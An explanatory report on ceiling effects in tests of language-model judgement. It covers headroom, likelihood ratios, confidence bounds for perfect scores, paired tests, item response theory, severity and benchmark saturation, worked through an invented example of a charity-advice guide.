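# Ceiling effects in tests of language-model judgement

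## What a judgement test measures and how it runs out of room

In a judgement test, a language model makes recommendations for a set of practical situations, and a grader compares them with experts' recommendations. Researchers use these tests to find out which model gives better advice, or whether some form of instruction has improved a single model's advice. The tests lose their value when scores get close to the top of the scale, which psychologists and statisticians call a ceiling effect. This is a particular problem when a model was already good before the instruction, because a perfect score afterwards looks like success whether or not the instruction had any effect.

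### The parts of a judgement test

A case is one situation with a question about what to do or conclude. The answer key gives the recommendation counted as correct for each case and the expert source that supports it. A scoring rule assigns each reply a number based on how it compares with the key, and the test score is the total or average of those numbers. Personnel psychologists have long used tests of this kind, called situational judgement tests, to assess job applicants. *Measure what Matters* (2025) applies the format to AI systems, with a psychologist and a patrol officer checking part of the material.

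Good advice rarely matches an answer key word for word, so scoring it takes some care. *LabOPBench* (2026) scores replies to its questions about laboratory decisions from 0 to 3. A reply gets 2 if its core judgement is correct but it omits key evidence or a verification step, and 0 if the core judgement is wrong or the advice is unsafe. The question writers have to record all scientifically equivalent answers, so that no reply loses marks for taking a different route.

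Many judgement tests exist to rank models. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, for which 47 business experts wrote 413 cases from their own work experience, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer would cover. Two experts graded every reply against the checklist and rated five qualities, such as reasoning and actionability, from 1 to 5. A case counted as solved if the average rating was at least 3 and the reply covered at least 60% of the checklist. The best of six models solved 56.9% of the cases and the weakest 18.4%, which left plenty of room to rank them. The designers created some of that room deliberately by requiring writers to revise each case until a smaller model met no more than 60% of its checklist.

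A judgement-transfer test compares a model's judgement with and without teaching, on cases that the teaching did not contain. Teaching means anything supplied to improve the model's judgement, such as a guide in the prompt, a set of documents, demonstrations or a round of training. The test uses the same cases in every condition, and each condition is called a comparison arm.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the design most clearly, although its 87 tasks are pieces of work with automatic pass/fail checks, not requests for advice. The researchers ran each task with and without "skills", folders of expert instructions that a model can open when it needs them. Across 18 combinations of model and surrounding software, the average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. A skill could cover a class of problems but could not contain the solution to a test task,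 since that would make it an answer key. The researchers also excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which probably inflates the average gain a little.

A test can have more than two arms, and teaching can lower scores. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on questions about over-the-counter medicines, using four prompts. Adding a checklist to the prompt made all eight better at recognising questions that had no clear answer, but overall accuracy fell for four of them. GPT-5.4-mini scored 30.9%, slightly below the 32.2% it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. Its advice had changed a great deal, mostly towards caution that earned no credit under the answer key.

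Researchers rank models using cases on which the models differ from one another. To detect transfer, they need cases on which the same model would answer differently if the teaching worked, and a test that ranks models well may have few of these.

### Twenty cases and a guide

From here on, this report uses an invented example. People who have spent decades advising small charities write a guide to handling money trouble. A researcher wants to know whether the guide changes a language model's advice and prepares 20 cases that the guide does not discuss. With the guide in its prompt, the model agrees with the answer key on all 20. The researcher runs the same cases without the guide only afterwards, and the model agrees with the key on 19.

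The base model is the model without the guide. Elsewhere in the field, the term often means a model that has only been pretrained to continue text and not yet turned into an assistant. Here it means the model before the teaching under test, which may be a finished commercial assistant. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, uses the term in this wider sense. It also describes an earlier edition of SkillsBench in which skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks. A score near the top can fall much further than it can rise, and the largest drop, 39.3 percentage points, came where the base model already did well and the skill gave conflicting guidance.

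The base model's default for a case is the recommendation it gives most often when it is given that case repeatedly. A single run does not fully reveal these defaults, because a case the model missed might be one it nearly always gets wrong or one it gets right nine times in ten.

Ordinary good practice explains most of the 19 agreements. It means gathering facts, stating risks and advising caution, which a capable model does in every case. Suppose that in one case a treasurer discovers that a volunteer has been paying suppliers in cash and has kept no receipts. The keyed answer is to stop the cash payments, collect the bank records, tell the chair, and accuse nobody until the records are in. A capable model would recommend roughly that for almost any irregularity in almost any organisation. The guide cannot raise the score on cases where ordinary good practice already leads to the keyed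 answer.

In a departure case, the documented expert recommendation differs from the model's default. One example is a charity that has spent part of a grant on something the funder did not allow. Suppose the model's default is to establish the full figures, take advice and then write to the funder. The practitioners recommend telephoning the funder the same day, even with incomplete figures, because in their experience funders forgive a mistake more readily than a delay.

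The departure case needs a control case, which closely resembles it but where the default is right. Suppose the same charity's only problem is an odd total in a spreadsheet that nobody has reconciled. Establishing the figures first is then the right advice. A model that had only picked up "ring the funder" from the guide would get the grant case right and the spreadsheet case wrong.

Headroom is the gap between the base model's score and the highest possible score. In the example, it is one case out of 20, or 5 percentage points. Even if the guide contained ten valuable lessons, the score could rise by only one case. On a five-point rating, headroom is 5 minus the average score without the intervention. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) measures distance to the ceiling this way.

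Some researchers divide the improvement by the headroom, which gives the normalised gain:

g = (taught score − base score) / (1 − base score)

with both scores as fractions of the maximum. Li and colleagues report an average of 25.5% on their tasks. The charity guide would achieve 100%, since (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 1, and it would do so on the strength of one changed answer, which could easily have changed by chance.

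A researcher who reruns the missed case with the guide could also wrongly credit the guide for a pass. Results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again, which is called regression to the mean. If the researcher chose the case because the model had missed it, the model might well pass the second time even without the guide.

### What a ceiling effect is

In clinical work, a ceiling effect occurs when a patient improves but the score cannot rise because it is already at the maximum. Strokengine's *Ceiling effect*, a glossary entry from a stroke rehabilitation site, gives the example of a five-word memory test. Most people remember all five words, so the test cannot register any improvement in their memory. Statisticians call such scores censored, meaning that a recorded 5 stands for "at least 5".

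A ceiling effect comes from a mismatch between a test and those who take it. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* points out that the Mini-Mental State Examination, a dementia screening test with a maximum of 30 points, has little power to distinguish healthy adults, who may all score near the top. The test was not necessarily designed for them. Likewise, the 20 charity cases could be a sensible check that a model gives no terrible advice and still be unsuitable for detecting what a guide added.

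In *Ceiling and Floor Effects*, the computer scientist Paul Cohen (1995) defines a ceiling effect for experiments that compare a treatment with a control. Strictly, it occurs when both get the best possible score, but in practice people use the term when both come close. His example is Mycin, an early medical program whose treatment recommendations a panel of judges compared with those of human experts. Mycin and the experts each earned about 65% of the available marks. The remaining 35% left room for Mycin to score higher if it was better than the experts. If both had earned 100%, their equal scores would no longer support the claim that they were equally good. Cohen adds that a program can reach the ceiling on a particular set of problems without being very good, because it might do considerably worse on slightly different ones.

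There are also numerical rules for identifying a ceiling effect, but they differ. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* follows a clinical rule that a ceiling effect is present when more than 15% of patients get the highest score. *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* instead checks whether the average is within one or two standard deviations of the maximum, and by that rule finds a ceiling effect at an average of about 27 points out of 35. Both rules describe the spread of scores in a group of people. One model answering 20 cases is not such a group, so Cohen's comparison of the two arms is the better guide.

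Saturation is a related problem in tests used for ranking, where the best models all score too close to the ceiling to be told apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as a reduced ability to distinguish among the models of interest, "often but not always" near a ceiling, and warns that no single score threshold determines whether a test is saturated.

### Where a ceiling comes from

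The most familiar source of ceiling effects is cases that are too easy. *SkillAudit* (2026) shows that this can happen even when designers try to avoid it. Its tasks, which cover 226 publicly available skills, are supposed to target what a skill provides and the model lacks without it. Yet one system, running GPT-5.4, met 76.3% of the requirements without any skill and 94.6% with one. Across six combinations of model and software, gains were smaller where the score without a skill was higher (correlation −0.90). Six is a small sample, and some of the correlation is built in because the gain is calculated by subtracting the score without a skill, but the pattern is consistent with shrinking room for improvement.

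A scale can also be too coarse. If graders rate advice from 1 to 5 and an ordinary competent reply gets a 5, an outstanding reply can't score higher, however hard the case. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models in online counselling, describes competent models bunching at the top of rating scales and favours adding rankings, in which graders compare replies directly.

The results of Arnal and colleagues contain a hint of the same compression. On the five-point rating the best model averaged 4.14 and the human experts 4.33, which looks like near-equality. On the checklists the model covered 61.9% of the requirements and the experts 94.9%. (The comparison is rough, because the experts answered only 33 of the 413 cases.)

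Sometimes scores crowd near the top of the scale because of the grader. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several language models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two judges spread their scores across the range, while others, especially Qwen3-235B-A22B, put most of theirs near 10. Harder problems might not have spread those scores out. The charity test has a coarse scale, since each case is marked either right or wrong. If the guide improved the advice on a dozen cases from adequate to excellent, the score would not change.

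The remaining source is a wrong or disputed answer key. A model then loses marks for good advice, and the real ceiling, the score of an adviser who is always right, is below 100%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many confirmed errors to labels copied from an older source without checking, or to questions with no stable best answer.

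Such faults can be common even in prominent tests. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard academic questions. They confirmed 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, sometimes because experts could not agree. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version.

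Those are mostly questions where one can hope for a definite answer, and I would expect keys for practical advice to be shakier.

The graders in Arnal and colleagues' study agreed only loosely about the order of the replies, with a rank correlation of 0.34 to 0.43, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. For 33 cases, the experts who had written them also wrote what they considered ideal answers. Other experts graded these answers blind and counted 92.4% of them as solved. A realistic ceiling for that test is therefore in the low nineties.

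In the charity example, one wrong answer in the key would be enough to reverse the result. Suppose the practitioners are mistaken about one of the 20 cases, and both their guide and the answer key contain the mistake. An adviser who is right about every case then scores 19, the same as the base model. The taught model scores 20 by adopting the mistake, so its apparent one-point improvement comes from a case on which its advice got worse.

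## Why an all-correct result carries little evidence

With the guide in its prompt, the model in the charity example agreed with the key on all 20 cases. How strongly this supports the guide depends on how often the model would get a perfect score without it. If the model has a 95% chance of agreeing with the key on each case without the guide, then adding a guide that has no effect would still give a perfect score in about 36% of runs (0.95^20).

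### Two explanations of one score

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It divides the probability of a result under one hypothesis by the probability of the same result under another. Let p₀ be the chance that the base model agrees with the key on a case, p₁ the same chance for the taught model, n the number of cases and k the number of agreements. If the cases are independent, the ratio in favour of "taught" is

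LR = [p₁^k × (1 − p₁)^(n − k)] / [p₀^k × (1 − p₀)^(n − k)]

If the guide raised the model's accuracy from 95% to 99%, the probability of getting all 20 answers right would rise from 0.95^20 = 0.358 to 0.99^20 = 0.818. An all-correct result is therefore about 2.3 times as likely with the improvement as without it.

Now suppose the researcher has ten departure cases, on which the base model agrees with the key only 30% of the time and a taught model would agree 80% of the time. If the taught model gets 8 of the 10 right, the ratio is (0.8^8 × 0.2^2) / (0.3^8 × 0.7^2), or about 209 to 1. This imperfect score on half as many cases is far stronger evidence that the guide worked.

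The gap arises because a correct answer on one of the 20 easy cases multiplies the ratio by only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, while a correct answer on a departure case multiplies it by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. An error on an easy case multiplies the ratio by 0.2, so a taught model that scored 19 out of 20 would leave odds of about 2.3 to 1 against the guide. Even if the guide worked and the model was 99% accurate, the model would make at least one error in 20 cases about 18% of the time, and the guide would then seem not to have worked. On the departure cases, the ratio is still 209 after two errors.

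The taught model would need 130 correct answers in a row to reach 209 to 1 on the easy cases. A model with 99% accuracy would get 130 in a row only 27% of the time.

Claiming a larger effect for the guide barely raises the ratio. If the guide made the model infallible, p₁ would be 1 and the ratio would be 1/0.358, or 2.8. That is the highest ratio that a score of 20 out of 20 can give against a base model with 95% accuracy. A vaguer claim, that the taught model's accuracy is between 95% and 100% with every value equally plausible, lowers the ratio to about 1.75.

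These figures assume the base model's accuracy is known, but the 95% in the example comes from a single run of 20 cases. An exact 95% confidence interval around 19 out of 20 runs from 75% to 99.9%. If the base model's true accuracy were 90%, the ratio against a taught model at 99% would be 6.7, and if it were 98%, the ratio would be 1.2. Both are far below 209, but they differ too much for "2.3 to 1" to be treated as a measurement.

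### How low the true accuracy could be

A perfect score also leaves the taught model's own accuracy uncertain. A model with accuracy p gets n independent cases right with probability p^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

The one-sided 95% lower bound is the accuracy below which a model would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. For 20 out of 20 the bound is 86%, so the guide could have made the advice noticeably worse than the base model's 95% and the model could still have got a perfect score.

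The same problem arises in medicine. *If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives a shortcut known as the rule of three. If none of n patients suffered some event, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Surgeons were later claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

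For a judgement test, the "event" is a wrong answer, so the rule puts accuracy at no less than 1 − 3/n:

| Cases, all correct | Exact lower bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 75% |
| 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 97% | 97% |
| 299 | 99% | 99% |

The fourth row has a reasonable number of cases for a test, but even a perfect score on them cannot establish 99% accuracy. The 59 cases in the third row are the fewest for which a perfect score puts the lower bound above the base model's 95%. A taught model with a true accuracy of 99% would get all 59 right only 55% of the time.

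Many researchers would not calculate such a bound at all. The usual method attaches a standard error to the score, and for right-or-wrong answers the formula is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the observed score as a fraction. The 95% interval is then s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 20 out of 20, s is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The formula reports complete certainty on the strength of 20 cases. With 19 out of 20 it has a different fault, since the interval runs from 85% to about 105%.

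The formula rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations has an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. Twenty observations are too few for that when the average is near the end of the scale. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition. They also simulated 80,000 sets of test results from models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse.

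Bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws new samples from the observed answers, fails as well. Every sample from 20 correct answers contains 20 correct answers. (Clinical researchers had the same warning in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), which notes that the common approximations cannot handle a study with no adverse events.)

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed score, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally plausible. For 20 out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%. This is slightly lower than the 86% given earlier because these intervals are two-sided and leave only 2.5% in the lower tail. The Bayesian calculation also gives the model an expected accuracy of 21/22, or 95.5%, almost exactly the base model's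 score.

Treating every accuracy as equally plausible is open to criticism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that when nothing has gone wrong, an analyst should use whatever else is known, because deliberately cautious bounds can mislead anyone who bases decisions on them. In the charity test, the researcher also has the untaught run. Someone who expected the guide to make little difference could pool the two runs, giving 39 correct answers out of 40 and raising the one-sided Bayesian bound from 87% to 89%. The extra data help to estimate the model's accuracy, but pooling them assumes that the guide has little effect, which is the point in question.

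### Only changed answers count

Because both arms used the same 20 cases, the researcher can compare them case by case. The model was right both with and without the guide on 19 cases, so these don't favour either arm. Evidence about a difference comes only from cases where the model was right in one arm and wrong in the other, and there is only one such case.

The exact paired test treats each changed answer like a coin toss. If the guide makes no difference, a change is as likely to be from right to wrong as from wrong to right. When d answers change and all of them improve, the two-sided p-value is

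p = 2 × (1/2)^d

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided, in either direction. One changed answer gives p = 1, which is no evidence at all. Five changes in the same direction give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so six is the smallest number that passes the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test would need only five, but it would require assuming in advance that teaching can't lower scores, and the skills and checklists in the previous section sometimes did.

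Even if the guide corrected every error and introduced none, the researcher could detect the improvement only if the base model made at least six errors. A base model with 95% accuracy makes six errors in about 120 cases on average. Because errors occur at random, a test of that length has only a 56% chance of containing at least six, and the researcher needs about 157 cases for an 80% chance. If the guide makes even one correct answer wrong, it has to correct eight errors for the improvement to be detectable, which takes about 160 cases on average.

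If teaching raises accuracy on departure cases from 30% to 80% without making any correct answer wrong, half the answers change. Twelve cases then yield the required six changed answers on average.

The paired test is more demanding than the likelihood ratio for the same material. On the ten departure cases, a move from 3 correct to 8 changes only five answers, which gives p = 0.0625, although the ratio was 209 to 1. The ratio was calculated as if the base model's 30% were known, while the paired test uses only one untaught run, which might have scored low by chance.

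Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison for language-model tests in general. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. By his formula, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Pairing gives no such benefit when the taught model gets everything right, because its scores don't vary and so can't correlate with the base model's. In the charity test, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 5 points with or without pairing.

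One changed answer is also about what one should expect from running the same model twice. Language models choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If the untaught model has a 95% chance of answering each of the 20 cases correctly, two untaught runs will disagree on at least one case 86% of the time. A researcher can check for this by comparing two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, because any apparent difference between them must be noise.

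The required number of changed answers rises again if the researcher tries several guides. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With five guides the threshold becomes 0.01, so the researcher needs eight changed answers and therefore about 160 cases at 95% accuracy. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues for combining pairing with a correction of this sort, using six models and 1,497 shared questions.

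### How much a single case can contribute

All these calculations gave every case the same chance of a correct answer, but real cases differ in difficulty. The base model might get 19 of the charity cases right every time and always miss the one about the misspent grant. The 19 would then provide no evidence about the guide, but a correct answer on the grant case would be evidence that something changed. A single untaught run cannot show whether the cases differ in this way.

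Item response theory, which designers of educational tests use to choose questions, describes such differences explicitly. In its two-parameter model, the probability P of a correct answer depends on the ability of the person or system taking the test and on two properties of the question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability and b is the difficulty of the case, measured on the same scale. When θ equals b, P is one half. The parameter a is the discrimination of the case. A larger a makes P rise more steeply as θ passes b.

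The information that a case provides about ability is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information here has a technical meaning. Adding it up over all the cases and taking one over the square root gives the approximate standard error of the ability estimate. With a = 1, a case contributes most when the model has an even chance of getting it right:

| Chance of a correct answer | Information (a = 1) |
|---|---|
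| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |

One case that the model has an even chance of getting right provides about as much evidence as 25 cases that it gets right 99% of the time. When a correct answer is nearly certain, seeing it adds little evidence, and the wrong answer that would be informative almost never occurs.

A move from 95% to 99% accuracy is large enough to matter on the ability scale. With a = 1, it is a rise of 1.65 units, compared with 2.23 units for the move from 30% to 80% on departure cases. But it is hard to measure, because 20 cases at 99% accuracy give a standard error of about 2.2 units, which is larger than the improvement. At 50% accuracy, 20 cases would give a standard error of 0.45 units.

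Cases with higher discrimination do not solve this, even though the formula multiplies by a². Take a case whose difficulty is 3 units below the model's ability. With a = 1, the model gets it right 95% of the time and the information is 0.045. Doubling a quadruples a², but it also raises P to 99.8%, and the information falls to 0.0099. A case that sharply separates weak models from mediocre ones can therefore be almost useless for comparing two strong ones.

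A perfect score is an extreme instance. To estimate ability, an analyst normally looks for the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. If all the answers are right, a higher θ always makes them more probable. For 20 cases with b = 0 and a = 1, the probability of a perfect score is 0.38 at θ = 3, 0.87 at θ = 5 and 0.999 at θ = 10. It never reaches a peak, so there is no finite estimate. An analyst can force one by assuming in advance how abilities are distributed, but the answer then owes a good deal to that assumption. Nor can the standard formula put two perfect scorers in order, since both estimates run off to infinity. (Linking the test to a harder one that shares some of its cases is a way round this.)

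### Cases that resemble one another

Every figure above assumes that the cases are independent, but cases in a judgement test rarely are. Suppose the charity researcher wrote the 20 cases by making four versions of each of five situations, changing the size of the charity or the name of the treasurer. If the model understands a situation, it will probably get all four versions right. In the worst case, where the model always gets all four versions right or all four wrong, the researcher has five observations, not 20.

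When several test items come from the same situation, the lower bound after a perfect score can drop from 86% to 55%, and the likelihood ratio from 2.3 to 1.2. In the paired test, six improved answers that come from two situations count as only two changes, which gives p = 0.5. The same applies to departure cases. If the ten cases are really five pairs and the model gets four pairs right, the likelihood ratio is about 14 to 1, not 209 to 1.

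Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without allowing for related questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On a test that gives the same mathematics problems in about ten languages, it was almost twice as large. Doubling the standard error has the same effect as removing three quarters of the questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

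Miller's correction adds up how far related answers deviate together from the average score. When every answer is right, none deviates from the average, so both the corrected and uncorrected standard errors are zero. The dependence between cases therefore can't be estimated from a perfect score. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters of related cases gave intervals of the right width at every test size.

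Running the same 20 cases again adds little evidence. It shows how consistently the model answers them, but 40 answers to 20 cases are not 40 independent cases. Rewording the cases has the same limitation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions when estimating uncertainty.

### Severity

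These calculations illustrate a general requirement that the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2026) states in *Severe Testing*. Data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A hypothesis that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) sets out the weakest form of the requirement, which is purely negative. Agreement with a claim is no evidence for it if the procedure would probably have produced equally good agreement even if the claim were false.

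The severity of a test depends on the claim being tested. Mayo gives the example of 100 measurements of water temperature, averaging 152 degrees with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, the claim that it is above 151 with 0.84, and the claim that it is above 153 with only 0.16. The same data therefore strongly support the first claim but not the last.

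One can do the same for the charity test. For each claim, the severity is the probability that a model exactly at the stated accuracy would have got fewer than 20 right:

| Claim about the taught model | Severity of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is above 80% | 0.99 |
| Accuracy is above 90% | 0.88 |
| Accuracy is above 95% | 0.64 |
| Accuracy is above 99% | 0.18 |

The result is good evidence that the model seldom gives the wrong kind of advice on cases like these, but poor evidence for the third claim, the one the researcher needs, because the base model already scored 95%. On the ten departure cases, by contrast, a model still at its original 30% would score 8 or more only 0.16% of the time. The claim that the taught model does better than 30% passes with a severity above 0.99, and the claim that it does better than 50% passes with 0.95.

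Mayo does not think a likelihood ratio can do this alone, and her article largely disputes van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend tests based on such ratios. She objects that the ratio compares only the hypotheses someone chose to compare, and both may be poor. One white swan is overwhelmingly better evidence for "90% of swans are white" than for "all swans are black", but it hardly shows that the figure is 90%. The ratio of 209 to 1 is open to the same objection, since it assumes a taught rate of 80%, the rate that best fits 8 out of 10. But the result does not depend much on that choice. A taught rate of 60% gives 84 to 1, and averaging over every possible rate from 0 to 100% gives 63 to 1.

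Mayo's other complaint concerns how the researcher arrived at the data. Suppose the researcher tried ten useless guides and reported only the best result. The likelihood ratio for that result is the same as if the researcher had tried only one. Van Dongen and his co-authors accept this because they think the evidence depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Mayo thinks the search changes the evidence because it changes how easily a false claim could have passed. At 95% accuracy, the chance that at least one of the ten guides would be followed by a perfect score is about 99%. On the ten departure cases, the chance that at least one scores 8 or more is under 2%. Mayo seems right for this purpose, since people usually try more than one version of a prompt before they report a result.

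A perfect score is more probable if the guide works than if it does not, so it must still raise the probability that the guide works, at least slightly. Low severity is also not a sign that the claim is false, and the charity practitioners may well have written an excellent guide. *Two Severities?* (2014) points out that a claim can be true, and even known to be true on other grounds, when a particular test has hardly probed it.

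An all-correct result on the easy cases only slightly increases the chance that the guide works as described. The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A sceptic who starts with a 20% chance that the guide works, which is odds of 1 to 4, should put the chance at about 36% after 20 out of 20 on the easy cases, and at about 98% after 8 out of 10 on the departure cases.

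## What a saturated result supports and what it leaves open

Like the charity test, many of the tests that developers use to compare language models leave little room for scores to rise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills, and found 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. A near-perfect score on such a test is still evidence that a model can do the task, but it is much weaker evidence that the model does it better than another model or lacks some further ability.

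### How saturated a test is

Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when it can no longer separate the best models and their scores are approaching the highest that the test allows in practice. If the test cannot separate the models but their scores are far below that maximum, it has stagnated. For example, five models might all score about 40% on a set of hard problems, and a new kind of model may later score well above them. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, name ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, as a test that stagnated and recovered.

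To grade saturation, the researchers compare the best model's score with the fifth best:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, m is the effective number of cases, and R is the gap between the scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap widens. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high and means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. An index of at least 0.9 counts as very high.

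The odd part of the formula is m. Akhtar and colleagues set it to √n, where n is the actual number of cases. Their tests range from a few dozen cases to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest tests would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever seem saturated. The square root is a compromise, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives the index for a test with 400 cases, first when the best and fifth-best models score 96% and 94%, then when they score 42% and 40%:

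| Effective number of cases | 96% and 94% | 42% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 (√n) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 400 (full n) | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The test near the ceiling has a very high saturation index when calculated with √n but a low one with the full n, even though the scores are the same. Even with the full n, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that researchers usually require, so a test can have a low index and still fail to separate its top five models.

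The right-hand column shows a different problem. The formula doesn't account for how close scores are to the ceiling. The same two-point gap gives a higher index in the middle of the scale, because standard errors are largest there. With the full n, the test with scores around 40% would count as saturated, while the test with scores around 95% would not. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high index values can occur at low scores. Some of their 29 tests may therefore have stagnated without reaching the ceiling.

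Changing the index's settings left the order of the 60 tests much the same but moved most of them to a different one of the five bands, usually a neighbouring one. Replacing √n with n gave a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original order, but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same band. Ignoring test size gave 0.88 and 23.3%, and comparing the best model with the third instead of the fifth gave 0.92 and 48.3%. The index seems usable for ordering tests by saturation, but the figure of "29 of 60" depends partly on the settings.

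The findings about what causes saturation also need careful interpretation. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an analysis of all the properties together, age and size had the most consistent association with saturation. The association with size is at least partly a product of the index itself, since a larger n shrinks the standard error it uses. Tests written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. This is encouraging for anyone building a test from expert advice, but the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and the study could not fully separate the two influences.

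Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping questions private does not protect a test from saturation, but only 4 of their 60 tests were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that result would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the data could hardly have shown a benefit. The answer formats were more evenly split, with 28 tests using multiple choice or similar and 31 asking for free text, and saturation did not differ meaningfully between the two groups. Asking for written advice instead of a choice from a list is therefore unlikely to keep a judgement test from saturating.

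### What the model can do

A near-perfect score best supports the claim that the model can handle cases like those in the test. If a model gives sound advice on 20 ordinary money problems, a charity with an ordinary money problem has good reason to consult it. Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard saturation in general as good news when the test is valid and the models have mastered the task.

A saturated score is evidence of ability only if the answer key is right and the model did not see the cases during training. Researchers call such exposure contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and adds that contamination may have inflated it. A model that remembers the answers would get the same score as one that can do the mathematics. A judgement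 test built from published expert advice raises the same doubt, because the model may have read the advice.

A near-perfect score also supports an upper limit on how often the model fails. For 20 correct answers out of 20, that limit was about 14%. But it applies to the average over all cases of the kind tested, so the model may still fail almost every time on some narrow type of case.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found kinds of question that models repeatedly get wrong in tests the field had largely retired as saturated. After a model missed a question about which of two events in a passage happened second, they generated more questions of that form. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small each got more than 85% of them wrong, usually by naming the event that happened first. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes worked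 out the correct order in its reasoning but still gave the wrong event. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had come out exactly, and did so on 20% of the problems whose answer was a prime number.

Those models date from 2024, and later ones may not share their faults, but the arithmetic still applies. If one case in 50 is of a type that a model gets wrong 85% of the time, the weakness lowers its overall score by only 1.7 percentage points. About two in three 20-case tests would contain no case of that type.

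### When the key hides the ceiling

Vendrow and colleagues investigated whether the last few errors on saturated tests are caused by the models or by the tests. Once scores on a test reach 90% to 95%, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder test. The team sampled questions from 15 such tests and gave each one to several models. They then inspected by hand every question that at least one model had apparently got wrong, correcting wrong answer keys and removing questions that were ambiguous or contradictory.

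The share of errors caused by faulty questions varied widely from test to test. It was more than half on 8 of the 14 tests whose old and new versions could be compared. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 in the old version to 4.3 in the new one. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those errors were real. For example, most of the models chose the wrong meaning of "it" in a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it" got full of ink. The scores alone therefore don't show whether the last few errors on a test are real or noise.

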